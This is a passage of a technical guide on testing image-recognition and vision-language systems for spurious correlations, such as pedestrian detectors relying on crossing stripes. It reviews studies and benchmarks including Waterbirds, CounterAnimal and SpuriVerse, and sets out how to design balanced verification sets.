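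Testers also need to cover the object carefully. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, in *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023), note that a mask cut to the object's outline still shows its shape, while a rectangular box can hide much of the scene. A tall, narrow box may also reveal that the object is a pedestrian, so testers should put boxes of the same shapes on the empty roads.

If a model can predict the label from only the silence in a recording or the background of an image, the coincidence is in the data, but the system under test may have learned something else. If the model can't, the data may still contain a coincidence. Ferrer and colleagues warn that noise reduction can reduce performance on the silence to chance while a correlation remains in the speech. Similarly, a mask over a pedestrian also hides the light on the pedestrian's clothes, so the test would miss a correlation between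 that light and the label.

### Traces of the camera

Some coincidences to test for are invisible to the eye. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) examined 47 vision encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other software to use. Many perception systems start from an encoder that someone else has trained. The team downloaded 356,459 photographs from Flickr with their camera records, and masked the central 95% of each picture so that the encoders could not recognise what it showed. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the camera's manufacturer from the encoder's numbers, with no photographer's work appearing in both the training and test sets.

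Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time. The classifier scored above 20% with every encoder trained to match images to captions, and above 30% with some of them. It did not reach 30% with encoders trained without labels or captions.

To test whether such traces matter, the team photographed 730 scenes twice from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph as a query, an encoder had to find the other photograph of that scene among pictures of different scenes. Some encoders did this almost perfectly when the pictures of different scenes came from the type of camera not used for the query, but fell below 85% when they came from the same type. In these errors, the shared camera type made the encoder's representations of two different scenes more similar than its representations of the same scene.

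In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) investigated where this sensitivity comes from. They recompressed the ImageNet training photographs using 22 combinations of JPEG settings, assigned one combination to each class, and varied how often an image got its class's settings instead of random ones. With random settings, the trained network could predict the compression settings hardly better than chance. As the link between class and settings grew stronger, the network became better at predicting both the settings and the camera's manufacturer, which the researchers had not manipulated. Its accuracy on the original test photographs eventually fell, while its accuracy on test photographs recompressed in the same class-by-class pattern rose, as expected of a hold-out that shares the coincidence.

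The second experiment used natural differences between cameras. About 40 million captioned web images in the Re-LAION-2B collection include camera data, and the researchers sorted their captions into 6,238 topics. Pictures of football, for example, tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. The researchers drew three training sets of 6.4 million images each, in which V between topic and camera data was 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396. Camera type interfered most with scene matching in networks trained on the set with the strongest link. How well the camera data could be read out of the networks was less clearly related to the strength of the link.

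For an ordinary network the effect is modest. With a ResNet-50 trained on unaltered ImageNet, the classifier identified the camera manufacturer 23.8% of the time, and the type of camera changed the network's scene-matching score by 3.5 points. Altering the colours and sharpness of training images and adding a corrective layer reduced these figures to 18.9% and 1.6 points, but lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.7 points. Yet the association between compression settings and class in standard ImageNet is so weak (V = 0.047) that most reviewers would probably ignore it. Camera and compression therefore belong on the list whenever they differ between classes, even if nobody can see the difference.

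### Heatmaps and unsuspected coincidences

Once a model exists, developers can inspect it directly, usually with a heatmap that colours each pixel by its estimated influence on the output. Heatmaps have had some well-known successes, including exposing a network that identified wolves by the snow behind them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, tested whether heatmaps also work when nobody knows what to look for.

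The researchers trained networks on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. In some training sets they planted a signal in one class, either a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as defective if adding the signal to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as sound if the figure was below 10% for every signal. They then compared heatmaps on a similarity scale. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high.

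For the tag on hand X-rays, the defective network's heatmaps scored 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the heatmap method, for similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag. So heatmaps can confirm a visible shortcut that someone already suspects. But the sound network's heatmaps also scored 0.46 to 0.61, which means heatmaps tend to highlight a tag even when the network ignores it.

A reviewer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without one. For these images, the maps from the defective and sound networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 under three of the four methods and 0.75 under the fourth. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods fail to expose an unknown signal. On their own scale, the three lower values mean that the maps differed a good deal, so the conclusion also depends on two other facts: a reviewer normally has no sound network for comparison, and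 a heatmap cannot highlight a tag that is not in the picture. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone looking for it.

The study included two other kinds of explanation. In concept activation, the user supplies example pictures of a concept, such as hospital tags, and the method measures how strongly a class score responds to it. Training-image ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but the scores for ordinary anatomical concepts did not indicate a problem. The ranking is useful only if the user picks a test image that contains the signal and notices that the top-ranked images contain it too.

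Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some had received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Information shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
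| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-image ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no method led people to reject the defective model. The explanations lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, but a 3 would not stop a release. Only people who had both a warning and concept activation rated it lower. Heatmaps are therefore better for checking a suspected feature than for finding one. To check one, the reviewer should use images that contain it, look at the class it accompanies, and confirm the result by changing the feature.

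### Automated searches

Other methods try to produce the suspects. The search by Neuhaus and colleagues covered all 1,000 classes of ImageNet. In the network they used, the score for a class is a sum over 2,048 internal features. For each class $k$ they found the directions in which these weighted features vary most among the class's training images, and rewrote the score as

$$f_k(x)=\sum_{l}\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)+\text{constant}$$

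where $\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$ is the contribution of direction $l$ for image $x$. For each of the 128 directions with the most variation, a program started from a plain grey image and altered it to make that contribution as large as possible. The team kept the ten directions whose generated pictures the network most confidently assigned to the class. A person then looked at each generated picture, five training images and their heatmaps, and marked the direction as spurious if they consistently showed something other than the object.

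This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained in 230 classes, including bird feeders for hummingbirds, graffiti for freight cars and eucalyptus for koalas. The team also found real photographs of feeders without hummingbirds that four networks all labelled "hummingbird". They selected these photographs because the networks got them wrong, so the photographs prove that the error happens but don't show how often.

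The search requires a network trained to resist tiny deliberate changes to its input, because pictures generated from ordinary networks look like noise. Many of the features it found also misled ordinary networks, but a system under verification may have shortcuts that the specially trained one lacks. A human judge also has to recognise each feature, so the search can't identify compression traces. An earlier search, Salient ImageNet, used looser criteria and reported 630 spurious features in 357 classes, but it missed the bird feeders.

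Müller and colleagues search the data instead of the trained system. They use a variational autoencoder, a generative model that compresses each image into a few numbers (10 or 32 here) and rebuilds the image from them. Individual numbers often come to represent a property such as colour or position. The method picks out the numbers that differ most between classes, and a person watches how the rebuilt image changes as one number goes up or down. In a collection of lemon photographs, this revealed that the bad lemons were mostly in close-up. In a collection of genuine and fake voice recordings, the suspected coincidence was the silence at the start.

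The shortcut was among the three highest-ranked numbers in all six collections the team tested, but most of those shortcuts were already known, which makes them easier to recognise. The results also depend on the model's settings, and one number can mix two properties, as when the patient's position and the appearance of the lungs changed together in the COVID-19 X-rays. The team also shrank the images to 128 by 128 pixels, which would probably erase fine camera traces.

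Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, proposes a much simpler signal, which is whether blurring a training image changes the trained model's answer. Kumar reasons that a model handles typical images by a shared rule, such as "water means waterbird", and memorises the exceptions in a more fragile way. On the Waterbirds benchmark, where 240 of 4,795 training images break the link between bird and background, the blur changed the answer for 169 of the 240 and for 293 of the other 4,555. Exceptions made up 37% of the images flagged this way, compared with 5% of the training set.

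The method needs no labels for the background, but a person must work out what the images it flags have in common. If the coincidence has no exceptions, the method has nothing to flag. The evidence comes from one benchmark and one training run. The result may also have a simpler explanation, since a strong blur removes the details of a bird and leaves the colour of the water. If so, the method could fail for a shortcut that blurring destroys, such as a small hospital tag.

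Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, study cases where one feature leads to several shortcuts in different parts of the image. They compare heatmaps from three models: the one under audit, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected feature. They mark a possible shortcut where the audited model's heatmap agrees with the feature model's in ways that the balanced model does not explain. They then group images with similar maps. In chest X-rays where they had deliberately tied a diagnosis to the patient's sex, the marked regions lay around the breast shadow and below the lungs.

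The 20% of images that the method ranked as riskiest contained well over 20% of the errors in every collection, so reviewers can use the groups to decide where to look first. But someone has to name and label the suspected feature beforehand and collect enough balanced data to train two more models. The maps also don't prove that a model relies on the regions they mark, because covering those regions had inconsistent effects and, on Waterbirds, widened the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups.

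### Context that may be legitimate evidence

People disagree about which of these features belong on the list. A feeder makes a hummingbird more likely, and Neuhaus and colleagues accept that humans use such context too. They call a feature harmful only if it is enough to trigger the label when the object is absent. That is easy to test, but it covers only false alarms. A detector that never reports a pedestrian on an empty crossing would pass even if it missed every pedestrian who wasn't at a crossing.

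According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, whether a feature is spurious depends on the task, so the background is spurious for classifying birds by anatomy but relevant for classifying them by habitat. Ferrer and colleagues discuss a harder case, in which age or accent predicts an illness because some groups really are at higher risk. They do not ask developers to remove the correlation, but they want any audio-based system compared with a baseline that uses only those speaker characteristics.

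In most cases, a feature belongs on the list if it can change within the operating domain and the system must still be right when it does. Crossing stripes belong on the list because pedestrians also walk outside crossings, and a car must still detect them. Age belongs there too, because young people sometimes get an illness that is typical of the old. Stripes could be left off for the factory site mentioned earlier, but then the rule that people walk only on crossings becomes a condition of use, and somebody has to enforce it.

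Asking whether changing a feature would change the right answer also identifies coincidental features that look essential. In detecting people, an upright posture is coincidental because people fall over and use wheelchairs. A visible human body is essential, since taking the person out of the picture changes the right answer.

Answering yes commits the team to a test, but the system may still use the feature. A detector may treat a crossing as extra evidence that a half-hidden shape is a person, as long as it also finds people elsewhere. Sometimes context is the only evidence, as when a van completely hides a pedestrian. An image-based test cannot fairly require a detection in that case, so the requirements should state how much of a person must be visible before the system is expected to detect them.

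### Ranking the list

The list will usually be longer than the budget for collecting images. A rough ranking can combine the chance that the system relies on the feature, how often the coincidence fails in use, and how much harm the resulting error would do. The strength of the association and the partial-input tests help with the first of these. The second depends on knowledge of the operating domain, since the training data may contain hardly any exceptions. A ranking for the pedestrian detector might begin like this:

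| Suspect | Chance of reliance | How often it fails in use | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painted stripes | High: V is 0.96 and stripes are easy to learn | Daily | Car hits a pedestrian away from a crossing |
| Camera type, if it differs between classes | Moderate: encoders register it | Constantly, if the car has one camera | Missed pedestrians or needless braking |
| Upright posture | High: few exceptions in most collections | Rarely | Car hits a wheelchair user or someone who has fallen |

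Multiplying these judgements into a single score would lower posture's rank because exceptions are rare. It seems safer to keep every suspected coincidence that could lead to a death, however rare the exceptions, and to rank the rest by likelihood.

Engineers can check such judgements with defect-based testing, which Sahu and Carlan adapt from ordinary software. The principle is that a good test case is likely to reveal a defect. Engineers choose a type of defect and a measure of whether the data cover it, add data where coverage falls short, run the system on the new data, and keep the cases where performance drops. They then repeat this for another type of defect. Sahu and Carlan would filter the candidates by how probable they are in real life and how hard the data are to obtain, and rely on the safety argument to establish which defects are critical. They give no formula for weighing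 likelihood against harm.

In one set of trials, adding artificial snow raised the share of stop signs that a classifier missed from 3.3% to 32.6%. Artificial fog lowered a railway-track detector's score for overlap with the true track from 57.7% to 43.9%. The railway images had already covered 712 of the 714 possible pairs of listed conditions, but fog was not on the list. These results show weaknesses in bad weather rather than shortcuts, because neither snow nor fog was correlated with a label.

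A trial like this can move a suspected coincidence up the ranking if altering a few development images sharply reduces the system's performance. Its results should not determine which images go into the verification set, because keeping only the images that one version of the system gets wrong would exaggerate that version's error rate and might provide little information about the next version.

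## Collecting images in which the coincidence is broken

To test for a feature on the list, the team needs images in which the feature or the label appears without the other, such as pedestrians without stripes and stripes without pedestrians. The team can search its existing data for these images, photograph new ones, or make them by altering existing images. These options correspond roughly to the three kinds of stress test that D'Amour and colleagues distinguish.

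### Three test designs

A stratified evaluation divides one test set by a feature and compares the system's scores on the parts. The radiologist who recorded chest drains in a set of X-rays was doing this. This design takes the least work when the images already exist and need only one more label. If the system does clearly worse on pedestrians away from crossings, that is a real weakness whatever its cause, and may be reason enough to fail the system. As with the drains, the gap alone doesn't prove that the system relies on the feature, because people away from crossings may be harder to see. A pass covers only the labelled features, and only if each group has enough images to reveal a difference.

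A shifted evaluation uses test data that differ from the training data in a chosen way. Testers might add noise to every image, switch to another camera or change how they gather the pictures. This design comes closest to actual use and can expose problems that nobody listed. It therefore suits a system that is about to move to a new place or sensor. A lower score shows that the old score does not carry over to the new data. But the new data usually differ in many ways at once, so testers can rarely tell which difference caused the drop. If the system passes, the result provides no evidence about any coincidence that the new data share with the old.

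In a contrastive evaluation, testers change something in an input that should not affect the answer and check whether the output changes. The two versions form a matched pair, like the photographs of skin lesions with and without ink. This design is best when testers can name a feature and alter it cleanly, because it gives direct evidence of cause. If two images differ only in the stripes and the answers differ, the stripes caused the change. The usual doubt is whether altering the feature also changed something else in the image.

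A detector that passes a matched-pair test may still rely on features that the testers did not alter. Its outputs may also be wrong, since a detector that never reports a pedestrian gives the same output for both images in every pair. Testers should therefore measure accuracy on each image as well as agreement within pairs.

### A two-by-two test for crossing stripes

A team can combine designs in one verification set by collecting new images that fill every combination of label and feature, then comparing the groups. For crossing stripes there are four groups, and the table shows the expected accuracy of four detectors on 500 images from each group. The stripes rule and the body rule come from the earlier example. The other two detectors are also invented. One recognises bodies but gives some weight to stripes, and the other ignores stripes but often misses half-hidden people, who in this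 example are more common away from crossings.

| Group | Images | Stripes rule | Body rule | Uses both cues | Misses half-hidden people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, stripes | 500 | 100% | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| Pedestrian, no stripes | 500 | 0% | 97% | 80% | 80% |
| No pedestrian, stripes | 500 | 0% | 97% | 85% | 97% |
| No pedestrian, no stripes | 500 | 100% | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| All | 2,000 | 50% | 97% | 91% | 93% |

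A detector that relies only on the shortcut is easy to spot. The detector that uses both cues is a more realistic worry, because it would score about 98.7% on a random hold-out from the original collection and beat the sound detector. On the images that break the coincidence, it misses a fifth of the pedestrians away from crossings.

The last two detectors miss the same share of those pedestrians, and only their results on empty scenes distinguish them. A detector that treats stripes as evidence of a pedestrian should find more of the people at crossings and also raise more false alarms on empty crossings. People who are hard to see cause missed detections but no false alarms. This test can fail, because a detector might use stripes only to confirm a shape it already half recognises, and it would then raise no extra false alarms on empty crossings. Matched pairs could settle such a case.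 Both detectors may fail the requirement anyway, but the developers need to know which fault to repair.

Collecting equal numbers of images for each group makes sense because the natural mix would leave two groups nearly empty. But the overall score then no longer estimates performance on the road, where the groups are far from equal in size. The team should report each group's score separately and, if someone needs an average, weight the groups by how often they occur in use.

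If developers photograph only the two groups that break the coincidence, a detector that had learned the opposite rule, "no stripes, so a pedestrian", would get every image right. Such a rule seems unlikely in a detector trained on ordinary data, but it is more plausible in one that developers have retrained on counterexamples, as a fine-tuning experiment described below suggests.

The groups should differ only in the label and the stripes. If the crew photographs colleagues in high-visibility vests away from crossings and collects its empty crossings at dawn, vests and dawn light become new coincidences, and either could produce a good or bad score. One remedy is to take all four kinds of picture on each visit: the crossing with and without a person, and a stretch of road fifty metres further on with and without the same person. This keeps the street, weather and camera the same in all four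 groups.

### Why a new city or camera may not be enough

Images from a second city can contain the same coincidence as the first, as noted earlier. How much they reveal depends on how often stripes accompany pedestrians there. If half of the images show a pedestrian, and stripes appear in a share $p$ of those images and a share $q$ of the others, the accuracy of the stripes rule is

$$\frac{p+(1-q)}{2}$$

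With $p = 98\%$ and $q = 2\%$, as in the original collection, the accuracy is 98%. In a city where the shares are 90% and 10%, it is still 90%, which could easily be mistaken for the accuracy of a sound detector on unfamiliar streets. The accuracy falls to 50% only when stripes are equally common with and without pedestrians.

A new camera changes colours, sharpness and noise, but a crossing photographed with it still has stripes and probably still has people on it. Changing the camera breaks a coincidence only when the coincidence was between the camera and the label, for example because all the pedestrian pictures came from one camera model. Even then, the crew must use the new camera, or the same mix of cameras, for both labels.

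The team can check all this before running the system by labeling the stripes in the new images, counting the four groups and measuring the association with Cramér's V or the difference between $p$ and $q$. If the association is nearly as strong as in the development data, the new images may still be useful as a general check, but they do not test for that shortcut.

### Birds pasted onto the wrong background

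Waterbirds is the standard example of a dataset for comparing groups. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) introduced it, and later work still uses it. Each image shows a bird cut out of a photograph from one collection and pasted onto a scene from another. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds are oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests.

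In the training images, 95% of the birds of each kind have the matching background. In the test images, half of each kind are on water and half on land. This is the two-by-two test described above, except that the two kinds of bird are not equally numerous. The makers also balanced the validation images to compare training methods more stably, and warned that tuning would be harder and noisier with skewed validation data, which most real developers have. They weighted the groups in their reported averages by each group's share of the skewed training set, so a high average is little evidence of good performance on the rare groups.

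Ordinary training reaches only 60% on the rare groups in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), compared with the 68% that Zhou and colleagues obtained for the worst group. The difference illustrates that benchmark results depend on the training procedure as much as on the data set.

A model does not need the skewed training images to show the pattern. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) gives results for CLIP, a model from OpenAI that learned to match 400 million web images to their captions:

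| Kind of bird | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbird | 90.5% | 99.1% |

CLIP classifies each kind of bird less accurately on the background typical of the other kind, as a model that uses the background would. If land scenes were simply harder, it would be less accurate on land for both kinds. CLIP must have learned to associate birds with backgrounds from its web images, where ducks are mostly on water, as in nature.

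The benchmark has flaws that a verification team could easily repeat. Some of its labels were wrong, and researchers now also use a corrected version. Images within a group can also differ in ways that affect accuracy. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), changing the mix of species within a rare group notably lowered the worst-group accuracy of most training methods. For the pedestrian detector, a good score on "pedestrians away from crossings" may depend on how many of them are adults walking upright.

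### Animals photographed in uncommon places

The pasted birds in Waterbirds look artificial, and the dataset's makers planted its coincidence on purpose. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses real photographs to test models like CLIP, which people had thought robust because they did well on variants of ImageNet. Its benchmark, CounterAnimal, is a shifted evaluation followed by a comparison of groups. For each animal they chose from ImageNet's list, the team downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people share sightings of wildlife. They removed unclear pictures by hand and labelled the background of the rest as snow, grass, water, sky and so on.

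They then ran one CLIP model on the photographs, asking it to choose among the 1,000 ImageNet names. They kept an animal if the model's accuracy varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group. This left 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The model recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow and 70.91% on grass. For vultures, accuracy was 87.76% against the sky and 41.84% in trees.

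| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, used to choose the groups | LAION-400M | 67.13% | 36.95% | 30.18 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 72.94% | 48.74% | 24.20 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.90% | 63.31% | 17.59 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.23% | 66.27% | 15.96 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B, filtered | 89.29% | 79.90% | 9.39 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.12% | 81.47% | 7.65 |

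All the CLIP models did worse on the hard photographs. Performance dropped less for the larger ViT-L/14 network than for the smaller ViT-B/32. Increasing the training set from 400 million to two billion images helped ViT-L/14 only slightly, while a smaller but carefully filtered set helped a good deal.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that models trained on ImageNet are more robust than CLIP to these backgrounds. That conclusion is less secure, because the team chose the groups by looking at where a CLIP model failed. This widens the gap for that model and probably for related models too. The end of the last section described the same danger, which arises from keeping the images that one version of a system gets wrong.

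Two later studies question how much of the gap comes from backgrounds. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, used software to cut the animal out of each photograph and put it on plain grey. If the background caused the whole gap, removing it should make the two groups equally easy. For one CLIP model, the gap shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5. The remaining 8.5 points presumably come from other differences between the groups, such as pose, distance or lighting. One weakness of the method is that the software picked the cut-out for which the model gave the correct label the highest probability, but a version that did not use the label left a gap of 8.8 points.

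*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) attributes a much smaller share of the errors to backgrounds. The researchers hid groups of similar image patches from a CLIP model and measured how much the match between image and label fell. They counted an error as background-driven if the patches that mattered lay mostly outside the animal. Backgrounds caused 6.23% of the errors on easy photographs and 7.26% on hard ones by this measure, while most errors were confusions between similar species, such as a jaguar taken for a cheetah. The measure probably understates the effect of backgrounds, because a model can rely mainly on the cat while the background still affects which of two spotted species it picks. Replacing the background tests that influence more directly, and it closed over 40% of the gap.

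CounterAnimal therefore measures both reliance on backgrounds and how difficult the images are for other reasons. The team could have separated these effects better by choosing backgrounds based on where the animals live, without consulting a model, and by matching the groups for the animals' size and pose.

### Generated images with and without the feature

Both benchmarks test one kind of coincidence that somebody suspected in advance. SpuriVerse, which Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, built for large vision-language models, started from errors instead. These models take an image and a question and answer in words, and their makers train them on vast collections that nobody can search for every coincidence. The construction had five steps:

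1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o then looked at its own errors and proposed misleading features, which left 1,717 questions. Two members of the team reviewed these, corrected the proposed features and kept 194.
3. For each question, GPT-4o wrote two short descriptions of a scene with the same correct answer, one with the misleading feature and one without. In one example, someone holds an umbrella in bright sunshine and the question is about the weather.
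4. An image generator made ten pictures from each description, 3,880 in all, for about $310. People checked that the pictures showed what they should and rewrote descriptions that did not work.
5. The team kept a question if at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points more accurate on the pictures without the feature.

This left 124 questions, each with its original photograph and the ten generated pictures that contain the feature. The evidence that the feature matters comes from the fifth step, the only one that compares images with and without the feature. The pairs are less closely matched than D'Amour and colleagues' definition requires, because the generator drew each scene from scratch and may have changed the layout or lighting along with the umbrella.

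Ten pictures per group is also a small sample. A model that is right half the time on both groups would show a gap of 30 points or more by chance about 13% of the time, and at least one of three unrelated models would do so about a third of the time. Some of the 124 may therefore have passed by luck, though luck alone would produce well under 124 out of 194.

Not all of the questions are about coincidental features in the strict sense, either. In 37.1% of them, the model answers about the most conspicuous thing in the picture, such as a person jumping in the middle of the scene, when the question is about something else, such as someone sitting in the corner. That may be poor attention more than a learned association. Another 33.1% involve objects that usually appear together, such as ski poles and skiing, which is closer to the case of the crossing stripes.

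Yang and colleagues then tested 15 models. On the original photographs, the best model scored 35.0%, below the 40.7% that guessing would give, and GPT-4o scored 17.3%. On the generated pictures with the misleading feature, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 50.5%, while the models scored between 68% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks.

The scores below chance result largely from how the team chose the questions. Each question began as a GPT-4o error with a tempting wrong answer, and the other models often chose the same one. The scores show that models from different companies share these mistakes, but not how common the mistakes are. The final questions make up about one in 450 of those that GPT-4o answered at the start, though the true rate of these mistakes must be higher, since each filter could discard genuine cases.

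Asking models to reason step by step had no consistent effect. A warning that the image might contain misleading features helped more, raising GPT-4o from 16.1% to 41.9% on the original photographs. The largest gains came from fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a small set of examples. The team fine-tuned two models on some coincidences and tested them on others.

| Extra training | Llama, misleading photographs | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, misleading photographs | Qwen, ordinary questions |
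|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Misleading photographs | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated pictures with the feature | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of ignoring misleading features, and that accuracy on ordinary questions fell because the models had been relying on shortcuts there. The models may instead have learned to avoid obvious answers, because the most obvious answer was wrong in every generated picture used for training. That would help on new misleading photographs and hurt on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Adding ordinary questions to the training reduced both the drop in accuracy on ordinary questions and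 the gain on misleading photographs, as we would expect under either explanation. Each test used only about 25 of the 124 photographs, so one answer changes the score by about four points.

For a verification team, the pattern matters more than which explanation is correct. The fine-tuned models look greatly improved if the team tests them only on misleading images, but tests on ordinary images show that fine-tuning made them worse on those.

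### Whether vast training data has removed the problem

A web-scale collection contains pedestrians in every sort of street and polar bears in zoos, so few coincidences hold without exception and a model trained on it sees plenty of counterexamples. Large models are also far better than their predecessors at recognising things in unusual settings. But collecting more data from the same world doesn't change the proportions. If 98 of every 100 captioned pictures of some animal show it on snow, collecting five times as many pictures adds counterexamples without making them any less rare, and a model can still gain accuracy by treating snow as evidence.

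Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified CLIP-like model with one essential and one spurious feature. When the spurious feature is prominent and almost always accompanies the right caption, the model makes many errors on images where it doesn't, so matching images to captions does not by itself prevent the problem. They also fine-tuned real CLIP models on images in which each class of object usually had its own background colour, and these models were no more robust than models given ordinary training with labels.

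*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) does not support the claim either. It covers 194 models from 16 families, including CLIP and its successors, trained on 24 datasets. The size and curation of the training data predicted robustness to spurious correlations more reliably than other design choices. This partly conflicts with CounterAnimal, where more data alone helped little and larger networks helped more. However, CounterAnimal compared far fewer models and tested only one kind of coincidence. In both studies, careful data selection helped.

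*SPELUNKA* (October 2026) assumes that vision-language models are still prone to spurious correlations and that nobody knows in advance which ones a given model has learned. Researchers are also still working on ways to remove them from trained models, as in *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026).

It is harder to tell how badly the strongest current models are affected, because the newest models in the SpuriVerse results date from spring 2025. Today's models may do much better on the same questions. Even then, a particular detector could still rely on the stripes. A company that builds on a general model usually fine-tunes it on its own images, and the detector can learn the coincidence from those images even if the original model was free of it.

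### Photographs, simulation and generated images

Scenes that break a coincidence are often rare or dangerous to photograph. For example, staging a scene in which a child steps into the road in front of a test car would endanger the child. Simulators and image editors can supply such scenes, but they introduce new coincidences.

| Kind of image | Cost | Control | New coincidences to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
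| Photographs | High for travel, staging and labelling | Low for scenes as found, better for staged ones | Staff as pedestrians, convenient sites, one season |
| Simulation | High to set up, low per image afterwards | Very high, with labels supplied by the simulator | A few human figures and walks repeated, overly clean light and surfaces |
| Edited photographs | Low per image | High for the part that changes | Visible edges, wrong shadows or scale, traces of the software |
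| Generated images | Low, about 8 cents each for SpuriVerse, plus checking | Limited to what the description specifies | Whatever usually went together in the generator's own training images |

An image generator has also learned from pictures in which pedestrians and crossings appear together, so a request for a person on an open road may produce an image with a crossing. People therefore have to check every generated image, as the SpuriVerse team did, which reduces the saving from generating them.

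Traces of editing do harm mainly when they differ between groups. Waterbirds avoids this problem because every bird is pasted onto its background, whether or not the two match. A system therefore cannot use the cut edges to tell the groups apart, and if pasting lowers accuracy, it should do so for all four groups.

COVAR, a benchmark by Agarwal and colleagues, lacks that safeguard in its main comparison. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an editing model to place each object in 20 settings, from beaches to kitchens, which gave 33,000 images. A CLIP model's accuracy averaged 23.78 points lower on these images than on the original photographs. Accuracy fell little or not at all for three classes and by more than 50 points for three others, so the background matters more for some objects than for others. But the originals had not been edited, so some of the average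 drop may come from the editing itself. Also running each object through the editor with its usual background would have separated the two effects.

The same precaution works for crossing stripes. An editor could make matched pairs by painting out the stripes in one copy of a photograph and repainting them in another, so that both have been edited with the same software. Better still, the crew could lay removable stripes on a closed road and photograph the same person with and without them, much as the dermatologists did with ink.

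A simulator can easily do this for any number of streets, but its results may not hold for real images. A detector trained on photographs may fail on simulated people because they look unnatural, or pass because they are unusually easy to detect. The emergency-braking system in a later section avoids part of this difficulty because the claims about it are limited to the simulator. For a system that will be used on real roads, it seems sensible to base the pass-or-fail decision on photographs as far as possible. Simulated and edited images can then cover situations that are too dangerous or rare to stage. A small set of real scenes can also be recreated in the simulator to check that the detector behaves similarly on both versions.

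### Checking that the test can detect a shortcut

A set of images may look well designed and still fail to measure reliance on the coincidental feature. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, noticed that well-known benchmarks disagree about which training methods reduce such reliance best. In published results for 22 methods, the best one on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark, and across all the methods the scores on the two were negatively correlated. Some of this may be noise, since a different method came first on Waterbirds in the team's own runs. Their main explanation is that the benchmarks measure different things. They propose three requirements for a valid one:

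- Ordinary training must produce a model that does much worse on some groups than on others. Otherwise there is no failure for a better method to repair.
- Different methods must get different worst-group accuracies, or the benchmark cannot tell them apart.
- The benchmark should agree with others that measure the same thing, and agree less with those that do not.

To apply the last requirement they needed a number for what a benchmark measures. They train the same network twice, once in the ordinary way and once with the images of rare groups counting for more, and compare how well the two models predict the labels in the worst group of the test set:

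$$K=\log\frac{P(\text{labels}\mid\text{images, reweighted model})}{P(\text{labels}\mid\text{images, ordinary model})}$$

A high $K$ means discouraging the shortcut makes the worst group much easier, so the spurious correlation was a large part of the difficulty. A value near zero or below means the difficulty has other causes. The table gives $K$ and the three measures for some of the benchmarks. A higher value in the last column means a benchmark's agreement with others falls faster as the difference between their values of $K$ grows.

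| Benchmark | K | Spread of accuracy across groups | Spread across methods | Agreement with similar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
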